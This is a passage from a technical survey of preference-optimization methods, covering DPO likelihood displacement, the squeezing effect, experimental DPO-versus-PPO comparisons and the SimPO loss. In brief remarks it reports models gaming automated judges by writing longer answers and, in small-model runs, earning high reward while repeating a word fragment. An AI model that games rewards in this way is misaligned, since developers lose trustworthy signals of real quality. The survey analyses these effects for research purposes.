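DPO training can succeed by its own measure while making the preferred responses less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can't distinguish a preferred response that rises from a dispreferred one that falls faster. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts with a log-probability of −10 for each response. Training ends with −12 for the preferred response and −20 for the dispreferred one. Relative to the reference policy, the log-ratios are −2 and −10, so the gap is 8 and the implicit reward gap is 0.8. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371, yet the preferred response is about seven times less likely than before. Very different outcomes give the same loss:

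| Log-probability of preferred response | Log-probability of dispreferred response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (start) | −10 (start) | 0.693 |
| −6 | −14 | 0.371 |
| −12 | −20 | 0.371 |
| −40 | −48 | 0.371 |

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. It cites six earlier papers that had observed the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same decline on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

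The finding was surprising because Rafailov and colleagues had written in 2023 that DPO's gradient "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions". One term of the gradient does this, but the other term can outweigh it.

### How one update can lower both probabilities

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that would raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on a single pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

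$$\underbrace{\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l}_{\text{preferred}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2}_{\text{dispreferred}}.$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss falls. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.6, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.6 and that of the dispreferred response by −2.4. With the lengths swapped, both responses become more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and finds it in margin-based losses generally.

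The inner product is large when the same changes to the network would make both responses more likely, as expected when the two share most of their content. If every response had its own logit, the preferred response would gain probability at every step, so it can become less likely only when responses share parameters. For a single pair, the dispreferred response must also have the larger gradient. Unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients, and a long response sums the gradients of more tokens.

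This problem arises from the steps that training takes, whereas Gopalan and colleagues studied failures at the minimum of the loss.

Training on one pair can also affect responses in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended, and barely changed the probability of unrelated text. But the step also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. With a large dataset, such spillovers could make a preferred response less likely if it resembles the dispreferred response in another pair.

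### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier explanations had blamed long responses, multiple training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed the first two complications by training on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average of the largest fall during training:

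| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
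| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call a decline benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The largest decline in the table, for Llama's "Yes", was benign because the model's answer still agreed with the statement. Gemma's much smaller decline for "No" was worse because some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

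Their explanation relies on how a language model scores possible next tokens. The network produces a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Any component that the vectors for "No" and "Never" share, such as one representing a negative answer, cancels in the subtraction.

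Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1, 1) and "Yes" is (1, −0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), which means less emphasis and no change in agreement. Moving the hidden vector in this direction helps "Yes" most, because it is the least emphatic of the three. If the probabilities start at 0.6 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.3 for "Yes", a move of two units changes them to 0.42 for "No", 0.01 for "Never" and 0.57 for "Yes". This simplified example keeps the token vectors fixed, but Razin and colleagues' theorem allows training to change them too.

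For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all the positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the gradient condition above. A higher score predicts a larger decline.

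To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. As predicted, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score increased. On the lowest-scoring pairs, they gained probability. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that the cause was low edit distance, meaning that few changes would turn one response into the other. Edit distance didn't predict the decline in Razin and colleagues' tests.

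In the high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer. The score therefore partly measures relative length, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version to filter data.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model write two responses to each prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

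DPO lowered the refusal rates it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Because the models already had some safety training, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most of the preference pairs therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like the preference for "No" over "Never".

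Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred responses prevented the drop. This is good evidence that the decline in preferred refusals was what made the models less safe. Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

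It is harder to tell why filtering worked. The filter kept low-scoring pairs, which were more likely to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Some of the improvement may have come from these clearer examples of when to refuse, apart from any effect on displacement. Either way, a developer who generates both responses from an already cautious model risks creating a dataset like the unfiltered one.

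### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied the decline in the probability of preferred responses by tracking many responses that weren't in the training pairs. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the probabilities of the original responses, rephrased versions and various other texts.

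During DPO, all of these became less likely. The probability of the preferred responses fell more slowly than that of their rephrasings, presumably because DPO directly pushed up only the originals. Since probabilities must sum to one, other outputs must have become more likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, which occurs when training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely.

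A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose four tokens have separate logits, and training takes one gradient step of size 2 to make a single token less likely:

| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.874 | 0.480 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.373 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.135 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Token D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rose by 0.174, with most of that gain coming from B and C. The gradient raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, which favours the most likely token. Lowering A instead spreads its probability among the alternatives. In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response cancels this extra lift at the first token. Once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the pushes no longer cancel neatly.

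To look for squeezing in a real model, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. The tokens don't necessarily form a response the model would write, because the model predicted each one from the preferred response up to that point. But the increase shows that the model was becoming much more confident in its top choices, which could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

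This account predicts that DPO should work better if the dispreferred responses are more likely at the start. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's win rate against the ordinary model was 47.3% before DPO and 69.3% after both models had four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, it rose from 46.8% to 60.5%. Training a model on worse answers is an odd way to improve it, so this successful prediction is evidence for the theory. However, the extra fine-tuning also brought the reference policy closer to the preference data, and better coverage could have helped for other reasons.

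*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text. It argues that squeezing comes from an unregulated push against "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that already have low probability under the model, rather than from preference optimization itself. Data from the current policy should contain fewer easy negatives, which may partly explain why online training often does better. But reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad responses. A thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), applies the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on the policy's own samples, and defines a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

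### When a decline is harmless

Some decline is exactly what the theory predicts, according to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. If one averages over responses from the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Responses from the reference policy must therefore become less likely on average. If developers fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred responses, and it matches the distribution of those responses, the preferred responses must also become less likely on average.

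A drop in the likelihood of preferred responses can be harmless, as the two-response example from the start shows. When 73.1% of raters prefer A, fine-tuning on the preferred responses gives a reference policy that answers A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. With β at 0.5, DPO's optimum changes these to 95.3% and 4.7%. The policy now gives the more popular answer more often, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 0.27 because B, which has become much less likely, was preferred in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

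Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested their argument with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses fell. Without fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero. Ren and Sutherland similarly found that longer fine-tuning before DPO made the decline worse.

The argument can't explain every decline. It concerns the optimum, where a response's probability can fall only so far. If the rewards for a prompt span 3 points and β is 0.1, no response's log-probability at the optimum can be more than 30 below its reference value. The argument also doesn't explain why "No" lost probability in the one-token experiments. Those had only one preferred answer, and any reward that ranked it above all the alternatives would have made it more likely at the optimum. Razin and colleagues also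 found displacement in models that hadn't been fine-tuned first.

We also cannot tell from the identity which responses become more likely. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may make all the responses in the data less likely and "extrapolated responses" more likely, which could lead to overfitting.

A falling log-probability is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. The most reliable check is to sample answers from the trained policy and grade them, as Razin and colleagues did when they measured refusals. Tracking the probability of rephrased answers can also help. If probability were moving from the preferred answers to equally good rephrasings, some rephrasings should become more likely, but all those that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely.

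Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more diverse and improve generalization, while a higher one went with better memorization of facts. They identify two signs that the process has gone too far:

- The entropy over the top few tokens falls, meaning that the model concentrates on one of them, as squeezing would predict.
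- The total probability of the top few tokens shrinks, meaning that more of it leaks to unlikely tokens.

Whether displacement does harm also depends on the task. A forum post has many good summaries, so probability that leaves one may well go to another, but a mathematics problem has few correct final answers, so a correct solution is more likely to lose probability to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

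### Keeping the preferred response likely

Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss called DPOP, short for "DPO-Positive". It subtracts a penalty from the gap in log-ratios whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy. In the example that opened this section, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2. A penalty of 5 per unit of that drop would reduce the gap from 8 to −2 and raise the loss to 0.798, which is higher than before training, so the policy could no longer reduce its loss in this way.

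DPOP gives up some of DPO's theoretical justification in return. In the example with divided raters, the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF makes B less likely, even though some raters preferred it. DPOP penalizes that decline too, so its optimum is different. The penalty also directly protects only the recorded responses, not other good answers.

More recent fixes weight the two halves of the update separately. DPO gives both the same weight, which shrinks as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, so the update may eventually do little to restore the preferred response's likelihood. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes losses in which each response's weight depends only on its own likelihood. If those weights used implicit rewards, the preferred response in the opening example would get a weight of 0.55 and the dispreferred one 0.27, whereas DPO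 gives both 0.31. The preferred response can still become less likely early in training, because both responses depend on the same parameters.

*ACPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first but fell markedly after step 1,000. Under ACPO, which acts mostly on the dispreferred responses, it rose by about 8.5 and stayed there. The gap in implicit reward between preferred and dispreferred responses was also slightly larger under ACPO, so separating them did not require the decline seen under DPO.

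Another approach is to replace the KL penalty in the derivation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines which replacements give a loss that is both practical to compute and resistant to displacement. The approach still derives the loss from a regularized objective, but adds a requirement about training that the original derivation lacked.

The simplest remedy is still the supervised term that Razin and colleagues tested. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in the likelihood of preferred responses, but it included no comparison run without the term, so it is unclear whether the decline would have occurred without it. Preventing the decline doesn't guarantee a better model. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed the original DPO.

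## DPO and PPO compared in experiments

DPO and PPO share an optimum, but this doesn't settle which does better in an actual run, and the PPO baselines of 2023 were weak or missing. Two groups ran more careful comparisons in 2024. PPO did better in both, by a wide margin on programming problems and by less than a point on a broad set of benchmarks. In other experiments, DPO used new responses from the model during training, as PPO always has, and the results make the ranking less clear.

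### Dialogue, safety and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues followed their argument about unseen responses with tests on two dialogue datasets and two collections of programming problems. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters for dialogue and Code Llama models with up to 34 billion for code.

A reward model not used in training graded versions of Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The supervised model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 then compared DPO's and PPO's answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42 times and DPO 30 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29% with the rest ties, which makes the result more convincing.

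The second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In the main comparison on Llama 2 7B, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's answers were much more helpful. But the two methods had not used the same data. DPO's training set left out every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, while PPO's included them. Pairs of safe answers are the ones that show which answer is more helpful. An appendix gives results for both methods on each version of the data, with helpfulness measured relative to a public model called Beaver:

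| Training data | PPO: helpfulness, safe answers | DPO: helpfulness, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.69, 99.5% | −1.62, 71.8% |
| No pairs of two unsafe answers | 5.88, 92.6% | 2.46, 80.8% |
| No pairs of two unsafe or two safe answers | −8.04, 94.9% | −2.86, 95.8% |

PPO leads clearly in the first two rows, but DPO does better on both measures in the last. On that heavily filtered data, the PPO model often refused to answer. In every row, DPO also had the small advantage of starting from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe answers. With the same extra fine-tuning, PPO's helpfulness on the full data rose to 4.47.

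The differences were largest on code. PPO received the true reward from test cases instead of a learned one: 10 points for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty, Xu and colleagues used an iterative form of DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests determined which were correct. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts:

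| Code Llama size and problem level | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B, competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B, competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

The abstract claims that PPO surpassed other methods "in all cases", but supervised fine-tuning was slightly better than PPO at 7 billion parameters. PPO's advantage appeared only in the larger models. Iterative DPO was worse than supervised fine-tuning at every size.

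On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one epoch, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The fall from 15.2% to zero means that DPO training damaged the model. This could be an extreme case of harmful likelihood displacement, since few programs are correct, but the paper reports no likelihoods to confirm it.

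Results on APPS also support the earlier argument about coverage. DPO's average score was 0.24% when it started from a 13-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on correct solutions, and 12.8% when the model had been. PPO scored 13.8% without this fine-tuning and 15.1% with it. Unlike PPO, which could learn from its own programs, DPO depended on starting from a model whose outputs resembled its training data.

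### Three settings that made PPO work

Xu and colleagues credit PPO's performance to three settings:

- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch, so that they have a mean of zero and a standard spread. A response's advantage is how much better it scored than the critic expected.
- Large batches make each update less noisy. The full version of PPO used batches of 512, compared with 64 in the baseline.
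- A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy during training.

They added the settings one at a time. The table gives the reward on Anthropic's dialogue data, the percentage of APPS problems solved in five attempts, and the percentage of CodeContest problems solved in 1,000:

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
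| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

PPO's settings hardly matter for dialogue, where even baseline PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. But they determine which method does better on code. Baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the model it started from, and far fewer than iterative DPO. A researcher who tested only baseline PPO on code would have concluded that DPO was the better method.

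The moving reference also changes PPO's objective. DPO's derivation assumes a fixed reference policy, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in total. When the reference follows the policy, the penalty instead limits how fast the policy moves, and a long enough run can end far from where it began. PPO's objective then no longer has the closed-form optimum that DPO targets, and the equivalence result no longer predicts a tie. But this setting added only about 2 points on each code measure, so most of PPO's improvement over its own baseline came from better optimization.

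### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison and colleagues asked how much the choice between DPO and PPO matters compared with other decisions. They started from the supervised version of Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, trained it with both methods on the same five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
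| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, and its average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The lead on any single dataset is less certain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 61.7 for PPO with the same UltraFeedback setup, half a point below the score in the table.

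The average also hides differences between skills. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

The choice of dataset affected the average much more than the choice of method. Switching from the worst of the five datasets to the best raised it by 6.3 points with either method, while switching from DPO to PPO raised it by at most 1.2.

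A better reward model improved PPO less than expected. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. When the reward models were used to select the best of 16 responses, the larger one raised the average on the relevant benchmarks from 56.9 to 61.1. In PPO training, it raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

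Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4. But when the researchers targeted only GSM8K, using its training questions as prompts, the larger reward model helped PPO raise accuracy from the supervised model's 46% to 62%. DPO can't use such prompts unless someone first generates and labels pairs of answers.

The pattern was similar on Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. The paper's text says that DPO did better here, which contradicts its results. PPO's average fell to 58.9 with the added mathematics and coding prompts, so PPO could also fail badly after a single change to the training setup.

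### Giving DPO fresh samples

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both their loss and the source of the responses they train on. An experiment that keeps DPO's loss but trains on new responses can help separate the effects of these two differences.

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues had the model write responses, labelled them with a learned reward model and ran DPO on the new pairs. The reward rose from 0.611 to 0.678, which closed about 63% of the gap to PPO. Human raters still preferred PPO, but only by 38% to 33%. On SafeRLHF, 86.7% of answers were safe after one round and 99.7% after a second, about the same as PPO, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's.

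This doesn't prove that sampling alone closed the gap, because iterative DPO also adds a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment has the same limitation.

On code, iterative DPO did much worse than PPO. The reward model can't explain this, because the researchers used test cases both to label DPO's programs and to reward PPO's. DPO's loss may be the reason, but the methods also differed in other ways. PPO generated new samples throughout training, whereas iterative DPO did so only between rounds. When none of DPO's five programs was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so in many pairs the model had written only the rejected program.

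According to Ivison and colleagues, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, used the IPO loss both with fixed data (offline) and with data updated during training (online). Online training did clearly better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data was enough to explain why. The offline policies became better at telling which of two responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses than the online ones.

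That split makes it harder to argue from the derivation. DPO's loss trains the policy to classify preference pairs, and the algebra guarantees that a perfect classifier, with full coverage, would also be optimal at generating text. Before training reaches that point, better classification evidently need not produce better text.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when new samples help. They compared methods on small bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets, grouping them by whether each method samples from the current policy and whether it actively lowers the probability of bad responses. PPO does both, DPO does only the second, and fine-tuning on preferred responses does neither. Methods with either feature did better than plain supervised training, and methods with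 both could do better than those with only one.

Sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.1%. A thousand pairs drawn from the reference policy would contain it about twice. If training raises its probability to 5%, a thousand pairs from the new policy would contain it about 100 times, giving the method many more chances to reinforce it. If the response had started at 20%, the original pairs would have contained it about 400 times, and new samples would add little. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline supervised methods can work well when the best responses are already likely under the reference policy.

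This helps to reconcile the 2024 results. Sampling should matter a great deal for a model that rarely solves competition problems, because training depends on finding its few successes and building on them. PPO's lead was smaller in chat, where models already give decent answers to most prompts.

PPO may perform worse when its samples are even slightly old. Ivison and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, so the policy had already changed by the time it learned from the later responses. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost as much as PPO's 0.7-point average lead over DPO, although run-to-run variation could account for much of the drop.

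### Broader comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 comparisons used models that are now old, and PPO is no longer the only common way to train on a model's own samples. Newer studies cover more algorithms but don't repeat the comparison between PPO and offline DPO.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. They chose three settings for each algorithm and tried three values of each. The table gives some of the resulting win rates over the supervised model:

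| Task and size of judge | Online DPO | PPO | REINFORCE with baseline | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2B | 62% | 54% | 66% | 65% |
| Dialogue, 2B | 67% | 57% | 64% | 63% |
| Summarization, 7B | 69% | 58% | 69% | 75% |
| Dialogue, 7B | 69% | 59% | 69% | 68% |

DPO beat PPO by 8 to 11 points, reversing the 2024 ranking, but this version of DPO collected new preferences during training. The result suggests that DPO's loss can compete with reinforcement learning when both use fresh samples. It doesn't show how DPO performs on a fixed dataset, where it needs less compute.

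It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inferior, since REINFORCE with a baseline did about as well as DPO. PPO may have been at a disadvantage. The third setting tuned for PPO was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the search didn't include batch size, which had mattered so much in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The DPO setup is unclear because the best value listed for its regularization weight is sometimes zero. With a weight of zero, the standard DPO loss would be constant and the model would learn nothing, so the listed weight must refer to something else.

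Each win rate was measured on 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. A 10-point difference is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, though DPO's lead in both tasks strengthens the evidence. But the models were very small, and some earned high rewards while repeating a single word fragment.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used more recent models, Qwen 2.5 at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 runs. The main results don't include PPO. The closest substitute is SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, which trained each model on its own answers to GSM8K questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% of the test problems after SGRPO and 49.1% after offline DPO, averaged over three runs. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4%, so it achieved much of SGRPO's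 lead over DPO without any sampling.

That lead depended on the task and the model. On MATH, a harder set of problems that the models hadn't trained on, all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 34.0% and SGRPO 32.5%. Another online variant cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.2% to 5.2%. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, but Li ran no online method at that size. The SGRPO runs also had no KL penalty, so DPO and SGRPO optimized different objectives.

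### How fair were the comparisons?

Equal tuning is hard to define when methods have different settings. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and values of β from 0.05 to 0.2, but only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, which was twice what had become standard. On code, they trained PPO for 16 epochs and DPO for one. They stopped DPO early because its performance was getting worse. More epochs would not have helped, but a lower learning rate might have.

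Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly. For DPO, they tried three learning rates and three values of β, and settled on the now-standard learning rate and a β of 0.01, well below the range in the earlier study. For PPO, they tried four KL weights and several batch sizes. Their small 0.7-point difference is probably a better estimate of PPO's usual advantage in general chat training than the large differences on code.

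Li instead gave every method the same learning rate and schedule. This removes differences in tuning effort, but it can favour whichever method suits those values.

Length is also a concern because automated judges often prefer longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer, which casts doubt on some of PPO's apparent improvements. *RLHF roundup*, published in the newsletter Interconnects by one of Ivison's co-authors, describes their PPO models as "extremely yappy" despite high scores on AlpacaEval, and warns against trusting that benchmark blindly.

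The detailed results support this. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. But its lead in the whole instruction-following category, which also includes the original AlpacaEval and IFEval, was only 0.1 points. PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, so it must have scored lower than DPO on IFEval, where a program checks whether each response follows the instructions.

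However, length can't explain all of PPO's lead, because much of it came from coding and reasoning, where tests or known answers determine the score. The dialogue comparison by Xu and colleagues is the result most exposed to length bias, since they didn't correct either the GPT-4 or the human judgments for length.

Researchers may also put more effort into a method they have a stake in. Xu and colleagues were developing and releasing their own PPO software. Ivison and several co-authors had built their reputation in this area partly on Tülu 2, a DPO model, but still reported that PPO was better. Four of DPO's inventors co-wrote the paper by Tajwar and colleagues, which recommends the sampling that DPO had removed. Findings that go against researchers' own earlier work deserve some extra weight.

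### DPO at equal cost

Most of these studies compare the best model from each method without accounting for the compute used. Ivison and colleagues report that DPO took 9 hours on UltraFeedback with a 13-billion-parameter model, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. If both ran on machines of the same size, PPO used about nine times as much compute for a gain of 1.2 points.

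A developer could instead use that time to try nine datasets with DPO. Starting from a better model can also matter more than the algorithm. DPO on Llama 3 8B averaged 64.1, while the best PPO result on the larger but older 13-billion-parameter model was 62.8.

PPO's lead over DPO nearly disappears when PPO is run faster. The version that generated 512 responses at a time took 12 hours instead of 60 and averaged 61.1. Including the reward model, PPO took about 22 hours to reach almost the same score that DPO reached in 9.

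The case for DPO is weaker when the developer has already found a good dataset and wants the best possible final model, because more DPO runs on the same data may add little. It is weakest when a program can check the answers, as with code, where iterative DPO brought no improvement.

A direct test would give DPO the remaining 73 hours to generate and label new pairs, then compare the result with PPO's. The iterative DPO experiments come closest, but they didn't match the two methods' total computing time. Spangher and colleagues gave each algorithm a fixed budget for its search over settings, but they used online DPO throughout, so their results can't show whether offline DPO, which needs less computation, would have done better with the same budget.

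## Loss functions that drop parts of the derivation

If DPO works well because of its derivation, a loss that breaks the derivation should do worse. Three losses from 2024 make this testable. SimPO and ORPO drop the reference policy, and KTO drops the pairs of responses.

| Part of DPO's derivation | SimPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference policy | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Implicit reward from the log-ratio of two policies | Replaced by average log-probability | Replaced by log-odds | Kept |
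| Comparison of two responses to one prompt | Kept, with a margin | Kept, with a supervised term | Dropped |

The inventors of all three reported results that matched or beat DPO's.

### SimPO: no reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a complaint about DPO's implicit reward. It measures a response's probability relative to the reference policy, which plays no part when the finished model writes text. They use the average log-probability per token instead:

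$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead.

Suppose the policy gives the preferred of two 100-token responses an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the other −1.0, while the reference policy gave them −1.4 and −1.0. With β at 0.1, DPO's implicit reward gap is 2 and its loss is only 0.127, although the dispreferred response is still $e^{20}$ times as likely as the preferred one. SimPO, with β at 2 and γ at 1, has a loss of 1.62 on the same pair, so training continues to correct the order. Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly by implicit reward were still in the wrong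 order by average log-probability.

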